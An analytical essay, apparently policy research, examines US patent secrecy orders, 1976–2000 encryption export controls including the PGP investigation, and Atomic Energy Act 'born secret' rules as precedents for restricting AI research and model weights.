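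Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples, but the last shows a weakness in the method. Alexander Fleming had published the name "penicillin" in 1929, so the word was never secret, and it became common after the war partly because the drug did. More generally, reviewers chose the important technologies, and people write more about important technologies once a war is over. The better evidence is that there was no difference during the war, when one might have expected words for important inventions to become more common than others. But the government also restricted information in other ways, such as classifying its own research, and the study cannot establish how much of the silence was due to the Patent Office.

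A bigger gap is that the test covers only public print. The programme was meant to keep inventions from enemy governments, which had spies and engineers, and Germany had built radar before the war without any American patents. Gross shows that the orders kept technical details from American readers, but word counts cannot establish whether they also kept them from Germany or Japan.

### Secrecy orders since 1982

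Gross also could not observe what happened to related inventions while the wartime orders were in force, because the Patent Office only began printing citations on patents in February 1947, after the orders had ended. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examines a later period in which this is possible. It identifies 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been released from secrecy orders.

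A secret patent cannot receive citations, so the economists looked at citations to the older, public patents that each secret application cited and built on. For example, an inventor might improve a publicly patented laser sensor, and the improvement might become secret. If other people would have learned from the improvement, fewer new inventions should appear in that line of work, and the original sensor patent should receive fewer citations.

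They compared these older patents with others cited by similar applications that were not secret. The two groups matched on technology class, filing year and whether the owner was American or foreign. They had received exactly the same number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order, so they looked equally promising at that point. After limiting the sample to orders that lasted at least three years, the economists had 505 older patents cited by secret applications and 1,244 controls.

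While the order was in force, patents in the first group received 1.35 fewer citations than the controls, against a mean of 3.31, a drop of 41%. The drop is 45% when the count extends to five years after the secret patent's publication. Subtracting one count from the other suggests a drop of about half in those last five years alone, so citations did not recover quickly after publication. The size of the effect depends on the method. A statistical model designed for counts gives a drop of 29% during secrecy, while stricter matching of patents gives 50%.

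Several checks support the result. Orders of less than a year had no effect, as expected, because patents in that period stayed unpublished until they were granted, so a short order concealed nothing extra. The number of later patents with similar text also fell, as citations did. Citations from more than 1,000 kilometres away fell by about a third, while those from within 500 kilometres did not fall significantly. People nearby may have already known much of the background and so relied less on published information.

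As in Gross's study, secrecy affected the military's own suppliers least. Citations from Defense Department contractors fell by about 27% and those from everyone else by about 72%. The larger fall outside defence also makes it less likely that inventors carried on as before and merely stopped filing patents, since firms there would have had less reason to expect a secrecy order. De Rassenfosse and colleagues admit that they cannot observe inventions that nobody tried to patent.

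Both studies found that secrecy reduced later invention and that outsiders bore most of the loss. Their agreement makes the finding somewhat more convincing because they cover different periods and make different comparisons. Gross compared long secrecy with short secrecy during a world war, when the government was heavily funding the same technologies. The later study compared secrecy with disclosure, mostly in peacetime, and found no significant difference between orders imposed during the Cold War and after it. However, it covers only orders that ended, so the inventions that agencies considered most sensitive may be missing.

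De Rassenfosse and colleagues also conclude that the Invention Secrecy Act achieves its purpose, because it makes secret technology much less visible. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they did not count foreign citations. The result therefore concerns American inventors, but the Act exists mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals.

### What carries over to software

The closest parallel in AI to a wartime patent application is an unpublished training method. Other people could learn from either, and both studies suggest that withholding the method would slow them down. University researchers and small companies would probably lose more than large developers with government contracts and well-connected staff.

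Someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it at once, whereas a reader of a radar patent in 1943 would still have needed a factory, parts and trained engineers to make a radar set. Secrecy before release might work as well for weights as it did for wartime inventions, but neither study provides evidence that a secrecy order could do much after release, because both concern inventions that the government restricted before publication.

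AI also advances faster than the technologies in these studies. Wartime secrecy delayed the 1940 patents by about 2.5 years, and the modern results come from secrecy orders lasting three years or more. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months.

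However, these lags might grow if the leading companies released less. Developers of open-weight models can read published research and train on the answers of closed models, so an order that cut off both would slow them down. The patent studies give some reason to expect this, but their estimate of 40% fewer citations can't be converted into months of delay.

Both studies treat slower follow-on research as a harm, since radar and synthetic rubber had valuable civilian uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the Invention Secrecy Act as a precedent for restricting AI research and notes that further innovation could greatly reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability. The treaty's supporters would therefore want to slow follow-on research, but the wartime record should still worry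 them, because secrecy slowed the firms closest to the government least.

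## Export licences for encryption software, 1976 to 2000

Export law, unlike patent secrecy, covers anyone who sends a listed item abroad, whether or not they seek a patent. From the 1970s to 2000 it was the US government's main way of slowing the spread of encryption. It is a closer precedent for AI than wartime patent secrecy, because by the 1990s the dispute was mostly about software, which anyone could copy for almost nothing.

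Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Before computers were common, its main users were soldiers and diplomats. The State Department put encryption on the US Munitions List, the part of the ITAR that lists the weapons and related items that need an export licence. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 authorised these controls. The listing covered any software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", whatever its purpose, so an accounting program that encrypted its files was legally a munition.

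In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. Academics were now doing work the NSA had thought of as its own. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned the IEEE, an engineering society, that a conference talk on the subject by Hellman's group at Stanford could break export law. The group consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway.

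The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the same study, identifies two purposes for the controls. They delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad, and they let the government monitor and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose access to more foreign messages, and they expected the controls only to delay this.

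### Applying for a licence

In 1993, a company that wanted to sell a file-encryption program in Germany could first ask the State Department to classify the program, a step called a "commodity jurisdiction" request. The company would hope for a transfer to the Commerce Department, because Commerce had to decide on a licence within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could already buy an equivalent product, and a judge could review Commerce's decision.

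If the State Department kept jurisdiction over the program, the company needed a munitions licence. The company had to wait for the NSA to judge whether the export would harm national security. State had no deadline and could refuse a licence on very general grounds, such as the national interest. It did not have to explain a refusal, and the reasons were sometimes classified. The company could not appeal to a court or any other independent body.

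Officials told the National Research Council that they approved nearly all applications, within a few weeks at most. Companies described a slow and unpredictable process. One had waited more than a year for permission to use its own encryption software with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had called the approval a "rubber-stamp" matter. Both accounts can be true, because companies negotiated changes to their products with the NSA before formally applying, and didn't apply if they learned that a product would fail. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that a licensing system is lenient.

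The NSA did not always make the final decision on exports. When a US bank wanted to send encryption to its branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and the contract went to a Swiss firm.

The government relaxed the rules in stages from 1983. In 1990 it gave the Commerce Department control over exports of products that only check passwords or detect tampering, because they do not hide messages from an eavesdropper. It also exempted encryption of any strength for banking transactions. Americans taking a laptop with encryption software on a business trip abroad needed a temporary export licence until February 1996, two years after the administration had promised to drop the requirement.

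### Key length

For most other products, the government drew the line at the length of the key. A key is a string of bits, each of which is 0 or 1, so a key of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values. An eavesdropper can simply try them all. If a machine tests $r$ keys a second, the longest possible search takes

$$T = \frac{2^k}{r}$$

seconds, and the average search takes half as long. Each extra bit doubles the work. The table gives the longest search for a machine that tests 90 billion keys a second.

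| Key length | Possible keys | Time to test every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

By 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, had built a machine for less than $250,000 to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the government had adopted in 1977. Officials had claimed that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to break one DES message. The EFF machine won a public contest by finding a key in 56 hours. EFF put its speed at more than 88 billion keys a second. A full search at that speed would have taken about nine and a half days, so the winning search was somewhat lucky to find the key after testing about a quarter of the possibilities.

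One such machine would have taken years to test every 64-bit key, but a government with a thousand of them could have done so in under two and a half days. Nobody could have tested every 128-bit key.

The 40-bit limit dates from 1992, when the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to move mass-market programs with 40-bit keys to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the number and thought it was probably a political compromise. The limit soon became obsolete. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days using about 120 workstations. A few months later an MIT student did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 computer.

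Developers can tell whether a product will meet a limit on key length before they write any code. The classified tests in Executive Order 14409 on frontier models don't give them this certainty, although officials can update the tests more easily as the technology improves.

### Code online and code on paper

Mailing a disk of encryption software to Germany was clearly an export, but it was less clear whether putting the software on an American server that Germans could reach was also one. The National Research Council could not find any formal document that answered this. In a 1994 letter, the State Department seemed to accept such a posting if the server admitted only users in the United States and Canada. It also seemed to accept posting the software under a file name that changed every few minutes, as long as the public notice giving the current name said the software was only for users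 in those two countries.

In December 1996, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration issued *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List*, which defined "export" to include making encryption software available online to people abroad. Posting the software did not count as an export if the person posting it checked that each recipient's computer was in the United States, warned recipients about the export rules and had them acknowledge the warning. Without adequate precautions, the upload was an export even if no one abroad downloaded the file.

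Under the same rule, a printed book containing the same source code needed no licence. The State Department had already treated publication more leniently than other ways of sharing cryptographic data. In a 1980 newsletter, it said that researchers needed approval to present such data to foreign nationals, but not to publish it in the United States. By 1994 it had cleared Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* for export but refused to clear a disk with the book's code. The engineer Philip Karn later challenged that refusal in court.

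Officials said the government controlled software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information on a computer system", not for the ideas it conveyed. A disk is nearly a working tool, whereas someone has to type in the code from a book and may make mistakes. Cryptographers asked whether officials thought terrorists couldn't type. The National Research Council was more sympathetic to the officials. It argued that any attempt to deny a technology to an adversary relies on several imperfect barriers, and that clearing Schneier's disk would have made it hard to refuse similar software.

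Printed code could be scanned into a computer, so the bureau reserved the option to control code printed in scannable form. But restricting books would have looked much more like censorship than restricting disks, and would have been harder to defend under the First Amendment.

### The PGP investigation

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. In 1991 the Senate was considering a bill with a non-binding clause saying that communications systems should let the government read messages. Zimmermann hurried to release PGP before Congress could ban such software.

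In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recounts that he sent PGP, his encryption program, to two friends on 5 June 1991. One posted it to Peacenet, a service for political activists around the world. The other posted it to local bulletin boards and to Usenet, an international discussion network, marking the Usenet post "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann says he thought this label controlled where Usenet sent the file, but it was only advisory, and PGP spread abroad.

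US Customs became interested in PGP soon after September 1992, when Zimmermann and a team of volunteers released a second version in about ten foreign languages. In 1993 Zimmermann learned of a federal investigation into how PGP had got overseas, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). He had not posted the program to Usenet himself, so the case depended heavily on his intent. His lawyer, Philip Dubois, said that Zimmermann never intentionally exported PGP and only "gave it to friends". In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted PGP to spread all over the world, but couldn't say so at the time because it would have helped the prosecutor prove intent. The case against him may therefore have been stronger than it looked, although wanting PGP to spread did not amount to exporting it.

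On 11 January 1996 the prosecutor told Dubois in a letter, which Dubois (1996) published, that the investigation was over and Zimmermann would not face charges. In a press release misdated 1995, the U.S. Attorney's Office declined to give its reasons. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reported that the prosecutor stressed the law had not changed. Since the case never reached trial, no court decided whether posting PGP had been a crime.

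The National Research Council thought the government's real concern was the number of users, because two copies of a good encryption program abroad would do no harm but 20 million might. If so, the investigation backfired. Zimmermann credits it with making PGP more popular, and although he is a biased witness, the press did cover the case heavily. He also reports that Robert Morris Sr., a retired NSA official, told him in 2004 that the agency had also feared PGP's published source code would teach many people to write their own strong encryption software.

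While the investigation was still open, MIT Press published the source code as a book. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) said that readers could scan the pages back into a computer, and that he was asking the State Department to clear the book for export. He expected it to be politically difficult to ban a book that anyone could find in a library.

In 1997 European activists did this on a larger scale with the printed source code of PGP 5.0. They took 12 volumes, about 6,000 pages, from the United States to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the work, and a group of non-Americans corrected the last pages at a hackers' festival in the Netherlands that August. Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008) describes the result as the first version of PGP that was entirely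 legal to use outside the United States. The books had come out in mid-June, so the ban on electronic exports delayed the volunteers by about two months.

### Key escrow and the move to Commerce

The Clinton administration tried to let people use strong encryption while keeping the government's ability to read their messages. Its method was *key escrow*, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key and officials can obtain it with legal authority. The first proposal, in 1993, was the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key for wiretaps. Civil libertarians and most of the computer industry opposed the chip, and by August 1994 Vice President Al Gore had signalled that the administration would compromise.

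The administration then used export controls to promote the same idea. In August 1995 it proposed to move software with keys of up to 64 bits to Commerce if the keys were "properly escrowed". In October 1996, when the idea was usually called "key recovery", it announced a broader plan, which took effect on 30 December.

On that date the State Department transferred all encryption to Commerce except products designed for military use. This sounds like a major relaxation, since companies had wanted Commerce to take charge for years. However, the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) said that the change "does not result in the decontrol of any of these items". The new Commerce rules also removed much of what had made Commerce attractive:

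- Other software escaped the export rules once its maker had published it, but encryption software did not.
- Commerce no longer had to consider whether equivalent products were available abroad. President Clinton's order said that exports could do harm even if they were, and that a court could not examine the question without exposing classified information.
- The Justice Department gained a role in reviewing licence applications.

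One important concession let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years, as long as they committed to developing or marketing products that had it. A company had to submit a business plan, and every six months the Bureau of Export Administration checked its progress against "explicit benchmarks and milestones". Key recovery products had to let officials with proper legal authority read a user's messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge.

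Selling strong encryption inside the United States was legal throughout this period, but a company that wanted to export 56-bit products now had to direct its research and marketing towards a technology the government preferred. The administration could not easily have ordered companies to do this.

### The January 2000 rules and what remains

The two-year arrangement was due to end on 31 December 1998. That day the Bureau of Export Administration published another interim rule, *Encryption Items* (1998). By then the government was making exceptions for whole industries, including banks, insurers, health care and online merchants in dozens of countries.

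In September 1999 the White House announced a much larger change, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put into effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, companies could export encryption with keys of any length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments, but other sales to governments still needed a licence. A company could ship to non-government users 30 days after submitting a complete request for review, unless the bureau objected. The embargoes on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place.

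The rule treated freely published source code even more leniently. A developer had to email the bureau the code or its web address by the time of posting, but did not have to wait for an answer or screen downloads. Posting the code did not by itself make the developer responsible if someone in an embargoed country downloaded it. The criminal investigation of Zimmermann over a Usenet posting had ended four years earlier.

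Later rules relaxed the controls further. The renamed export bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), allowed companies to export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence after a 30-day review. In 2010 it dropped the wait for less sensitive products. Since March 2021, developers who publish source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", roughly methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or that their designers have not published. Some sensitive products still need a review, some sales to foreign governments need a licence, and military encryption remains on the Munitions List.

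### Why the government gave way

Industry pressure is the best-documented explanation for the January rules. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes them as the result of a long struggle between computer companies and the government, and says that the industry saw them as a victory. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad and had support in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, three House committees approved the SAFE Act, a bill that would have forced the administration to relax the controls. Congress never passed it, but the possibility that it would gave the administration good reason to write its own rules first.

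Foreign competition strengthened the industry's argument, since surveys kept finding encryption products made outside the United States. But competition alone cannot explain the timing, because the administration knew about these products in 1996 and decided they should not affect licensing. By 2000 the administration was more concerned about competition, and in the January rule it promised to make sure American exporters were not at a disadvantage if the European Union let its companies export encryption freely to certain countries.

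The lawsuits probably mattered most for published source code. Cases brought by Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger had left courts divided over whether such code was protected speech, and the government risked losing. The 2000 rule gave people who published code almost everything they could have won in court. But it also freed commercial products, whatever their key length, which a narrow ruling on source code would not have required.

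The intelligence agencies may also have changed their minds. The Financial Cryptography post calls the 2000 rules "a tactical withdrawal from ground that wasn't sustainable". The agencies' internal reasoning is not public, but the rules fit this account fairly well. The government mostly stopped trying to delay the spread of encryption, which officials had never expected to delay forever. It kept the technical reviews, which showed it how new products worked, and the power to block some sales to foreign governments, which were among the NSA's main targets.

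These explanations overlap and cannot be ranked precisely on the surviving evidence. Industry pressure probably determined when the change came, because the agencies had known for years that the controls could only delay the spread of strong encryption, but kept the controls until the companies had strong support in Congress.

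## How encryption spread despite the controls, and what the controls cost

Officials expected the export controls only to delay strong encryption, so its spread by 2000 does not prove that the controls failed. The better test is how long they delayed it, and for whom. The controls did delay strong encryption in ordinary office software, but determined users could get it elsewhere.

### Slower spread in mass-market software

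The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and the controls kept strong encryption out of much of what they sold abroad. Few foreign companies offered a substitute with encryption built into an ordinary program. The Commerce Department and the NSA looked for general-purpose foreign software of this kind and found none. Customers abroad could buy separate encryption programs, but people use these less because they are less convenient.

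One objection is that few Americans encrypted anything either, although no law stopped them. The council thought that lack of interest and the export controls both contributed, and it did not try to separate their effects. American users would make a poor comparison group because the controls weakened their software too. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States, but the download version had weaker encryption because foreigners could get it. Most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4.0 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often wouldn't.

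Diffie and Landau wanted looser controls but called the existing ones "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption at home and abroad. American computer companies depended on foreign customers, so they needed products they could export. A stronger version for Americans would have cost extra to make and support, and foreign customers would have realized that theirs was inferior. Companies could not easily add encryption later, because security works best when engineers design it into a product from the start. Jarvis and Martin's study of 1990s encryption policy, *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, likewise found that manufacturers often made only the weaker version.

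Diffie and Landau also explain why even weak encryption hinders eavesdroppers when it is widely used. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording. If few people encrypt, an encrypted message stands out and the equipment records it. If many people encrypt, even with 40-bit keys, the equipment can't identify which messages matter and the eavesdropper runs out of storage.

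By their account, the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. But most of those years are weak evidence that the controls worked, because hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption until the 1970s. The early 1990s are stronger evidence, because companies then wanted to sell encryption and the controls changed what they shipped.

### Counting foreign products

Critics of the controls answered with lists of foreign encryption products. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began one in 1993. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated it at George Washington University. They posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, tried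 to repeat the survey. They collected about 600 products by asking readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, then found more on Wikipedia, in app stores and on GitHub.

| | 1999 survey | 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign products | 805 | 546 |
| Foreign countries producing them | 35 | 54 |
| Largest foreign producer | United Kingdom (139) | Germany (112) |
| Foreign companies or other suppliers | 512, including distributors | 374 |
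| Basis for judging quality | Products bought or downloaded | Marketing material |

In 1999 at least 167 of the foreign products, about a fifth, used algorithms that allowed longer keys than the 56 bits of DES. Some of their makers had built a business on selling encryption that the American rules kept US companies from exporting. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European internet banking market. Baltimore Technologies, an Anglo-Irish company, sold a program that rerouted traffic from 40-bit export browsers through its own 128-bit encryption.

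Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey, and two of the survey's five authors worked for the security company Network Associates. These ties matter less for the survey's list, which readers could check, than for its judgement that foreign and American products were of similar quality on average.

The National Research Council had looked at brochures and manuals from the earlier list and found some alarming designs. One British product accepted a single-character key. An Israeli product let users set the minimum key length to zero and had a "super-password" supplied by the manufacturer. The council doubted that American stand-alone products were any better, but its examples show that being on a list was weak evidence of a product's security. By then Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but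 physical copies of fewer than a tenth of them.

A count also gives a hobbyist's file scrambler the same weight as a web browser, so it cannot show how many people encrypted their messages. Schneier and colleagues go too far in saying that the 1999 survey showed the controls "did nothing" to reduce availability around the world, because nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. There might have been fewer foreign ones, since Brokat would have faced stronger American competition.

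The 2016 survey is even weaker evidence about the old controls, most of which had ended 16 years earlier. Its purpose was to show that criminals could avoid a proposed American requirement for government access to encrypted data. The fall from 805 to 546 does not show that foreign supply shrank, because both figures are lower bounds. The survey does show how easily encryption software moves between countries. TrueCrypt's anonymous developers abandoned the disk encryption program in 2014, and other programmers continued it in separate versions based in France, Germany and Tanzania.

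Still, a government or criminal group needs only one good product. The National Research Council accepted that some foreign intelligence targets already used practically unbreakable encryption, and that major powers tended to develop their own. It also listed legal ways around the controls. For example, an American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, and the partner could then add the encryption. RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, announced in 1996 that it would help fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

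### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

Outsiders can also rediscover an idea that a government has kept secret. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, wrote a secret report on the possibility of what is now called public-key cryptography. His colleague Clifford Cocks described a practical system in November 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, wrote further reports in 1974 and 1976, according to the reference list of a textbook on Safari Books Online.

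One of the methods that GCHQ later claimed is now called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Two people publicly agree on a prime number $p$ and another number $g$. One picks a secret number $a$ and sends the remainder when $g^a$ is divided by $p$. The other picks a secret $b$ and sends the remainder for $g^b$. Each raises the number received to their own secret power, and both get the same key, because

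$$(g^b)^a \equiv (g^a)^b \pmod p$$

With $p = 23$, $g = 5$, and secret powers 6 and 15, the two people send each other 8 and 19, and both arrive at the key 2. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 but has to work out one of the secret powers to find the key. That is easy for a prime as small as 23 but impractical for a well-chosen prime hundreds of digits long.

Diffie and Hellman published this method in 1976 without knowing about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced RSA. The mathematics site The Aperiodical describes it as essentially what Cocks had found four years earlier. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

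Academics took six years to reach Ellis's general idea and four to reach Cocks's system, though neither seems to have leaked. They also found more uses for the idea. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British did not see it as a way to manage keys and did not think of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. Those needs were obvious to people trying to secure business communications, but less so to people working for the military.

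This is only one case, and it is famous because the coincidence was so striking. Secret inventions that nobody has repeated may still be secret, so this case is poor evidence that four to six years is the typical delay.

### Estimates of lost sales

Companies complained most about lost sales, but the estimates of those losses differ enormously.

| Who produced the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
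|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association, cited by the Software Publishers Association | $160 million in 1993 | Losses known from a survey |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion, estimated in 1993 | Revenue "at risk" because companies could not sell software with DES or similar encryption worldwide |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion in 2000 | Potential loss of sales of encryption products |
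| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion in 2000 | Potential loss of sales of associated computer systems |
| Economic Strategy Institute | $35–96 billion over five years | Industry's direct losses, plus indirect losses to other businesses |

The first four figures came to the National Research Council from trade groups whose members wanted looser controls. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, published the last figure in April 1998. Gillogly (1998) reports in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* that the study's main author, Erik Olbeter, called it the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry. News summaries of the study do not name its funders. The study counted, for example, the savings that companies missed because security worries kept them off cheaper networks.

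*Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*, a news item circulated by McCullagh (1998), gives the upper figure as $96 billion, rising to $140 billion with key escrow. The extra $44 billion is almost $9 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that mandatory key escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year.

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as a lost sale. Suppose a French bank asks for bids on a system with strong encryption, and an American company stays out because it expects to wait too long for a licence. The company might have lost on price anyway, so it is unclear whether the controls lost it the sale. It is also unclear whether the loss is the value of the encryption or of the whole system. Customers bought Lotus Notes to work together, for instance, but the National Research Council thought it would not have been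 a viable product without encryption. The council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100, and was confident only that it was worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year.

Lost sales also overstate the loss to the country. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs* (2000) that the engineers and equipment behind a lost export can still produce something else, though less efficiently. It put the one-time loss of national income from US export controls in general at 5% to 35% of lost sales, and used 10% to 15% for its central estimate. At 10% to 15%, the Business Software Alliance's $6–9 billion would mean a national loss of roughly $0.6–1.4 billion. That leaves out any lasting damage to innovation, which economists find much harder to estimate.

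The argument worked despite the poor quality of the figures. Jarvis and Martin asked 55 people for interviews about key escrow, and about a fifth agreed. They concluded that the government dropped the policy mainly because industry argued that it would limit the global growth of American technology companies. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because there were few interviews and the participants had reputations to protect.

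The controls also left some American businesses less secure. One multinational told the National Research Council about a break-in at a customer support office in China, where the intruders apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the informal exception for American-controlled firms did not easily cover it.

### FREAK and Logjam

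Some of the weak encryption stayed in use after the rules that had required it changed in 2000. In the 1990s, mass-market software that used 40-bit keys for messages qualified for easier export only if the public-key step that set up those keys used numbers of at most 512 bits. Web servers kept these "export" modes so that old browsers could connect. Many administrators never switched them off after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers disclosed two ways to exploit them.

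A browser and a server start a secure connection by agreeing on which encryption to use. In the FREAK attack, someone who could intercept and alter the traffic changed the browser's request to ask for export-grade RSA. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and a bug made many browsers accept it even though they hadn't asked for it. RSA is secure only if it is hard to find the two primes whose product forms part of the public key. By 2015, an attacker could find them for a 512-bit key in about seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same export key for long periods, so an attacker who had found its primes could use them to attack later connections too.

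Logjam did the same to Diffie–Hellman key exchange, but exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself rather than a browser bug. Most of the work of breaking the exchange depends only on the prime it uses, and many servers used the same few primes. After about a week of computation on one 512-bit prime, researchers needed about a minute to break each connection that used it.

University of Michigan researchers found that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable to FREAK when it became public in March 2015. The share was 12.2% among servers for the million most popular domain names. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) found that 8.4% of secure sites among the top million domains accepted the weak mode that Logjam exploited.

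These percentages count servers that would accept weak encryption, not connections that anyone broke. To break a connection, an attacker also needed a vulnerable browser and a position between it and the server. The export rules were only partly to blame, since programmers wrote the bugs and administrators could have removed the old modes at any time after 2000. But without the rules, there would have been little reason to build those modes.

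### Encryption code and frontier models as things to contain

Encryption software escaped control partly because it was easy to copy, and model weights are easy to copy too. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a fast office connection of one gigabit a second can send in a little over two hours. Printing, the method used to get PGP to Europe, is impractical for a model this size, but it is also unnecessary once the weights are online. Printed in hexadecimal at 5,000 characters a page, the weights would fill 400 million pages, compared with 6,000 for PGP.

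PGP worked on an ordinary home computer, but a frontier model needs specialised hardware to run at full size. Governments can try to control that hardware, an option they never really had with encryption.

Encryption and AI models differ most in how easily others can develop them independently. A few academics could reinvent public-key cryptography with mathematics and little equipment, and a small company could turn the result into a product. The National Research Council warned that foreign competitors were especially likely to appear in software because it needed less capital than manufacturing. Far fewer organisations can train a leading AI model, because it costs much more than writing an encryption program. The council also pointed out that a single country with weak controls is enough to produce a competitor, and this still applies to AI. Chinese developers have the skilled people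 and enough computing power to stay within months of the best American models.

People who encrypt their messages generally want the software on their own machines, because a company that encrypts for them could read the messages. Many users of AI models accept API access instead, so an export control on a closed model is much more likely to work than the one on PGP was, unless someone steals the weights.

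The encryption controls were most effective at keeping strong encryption from casual users, which suited the NSA because mass use threatened its eavesdropping. They were least effective against determined groups. A model that can help with a serious cyberattack might be dangerous in the hands of one capable group, and keeping the model out of popular products would do little to stop that group.

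## Nuclear information that is secret from creation

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment the information exists, without requiring a patent application, as a secrecy order does, or an export, as export controls do. It can therefore cover a design that a physicist worked out alone at home and never tried to patent, sell or send abroad.

### Restricted Data

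Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, when it took nuclear weapons development away from the military and gave it to a civilian commission. The 1954 version defines Restricted Data as "all data" concerning any of these subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of "special nuclear material", mainly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

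Restricted Data is secret by default, whoever produced it, which is why people call it "born secret". The only exception is data that the government has removed from the category. Most other classified information starts out open and becomes secret when an official classifies it. FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains that the government also normally has to own or control such information before classifying it.

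It is a crime to communicate Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it for either purpose. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to commit this crime. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. Zhang and Henderson write in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

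The Department of Energy, which now administers these rules, has narrowed them for private work. Secrecy News (2001) reported that public interest groups had objected to classifying privately generated information at all, and that the department responded with a regulation in the late 1990s. Under the current version (eCFR), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide, in writing, whether information that a private person generated without a government contract is Restricted Data. The department must then announce the decision publicly, but the notice need not give any details (CustomsMobile).

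This rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that information can be born secret. If the Secretary has to decide first, private information seems to become secret by decision, like other classified information. The department could reply that the Secretary only confirms a status the information already had. The difference would matter to someone who published before the decision, but the only court case directly about born-secret information predates the rule.

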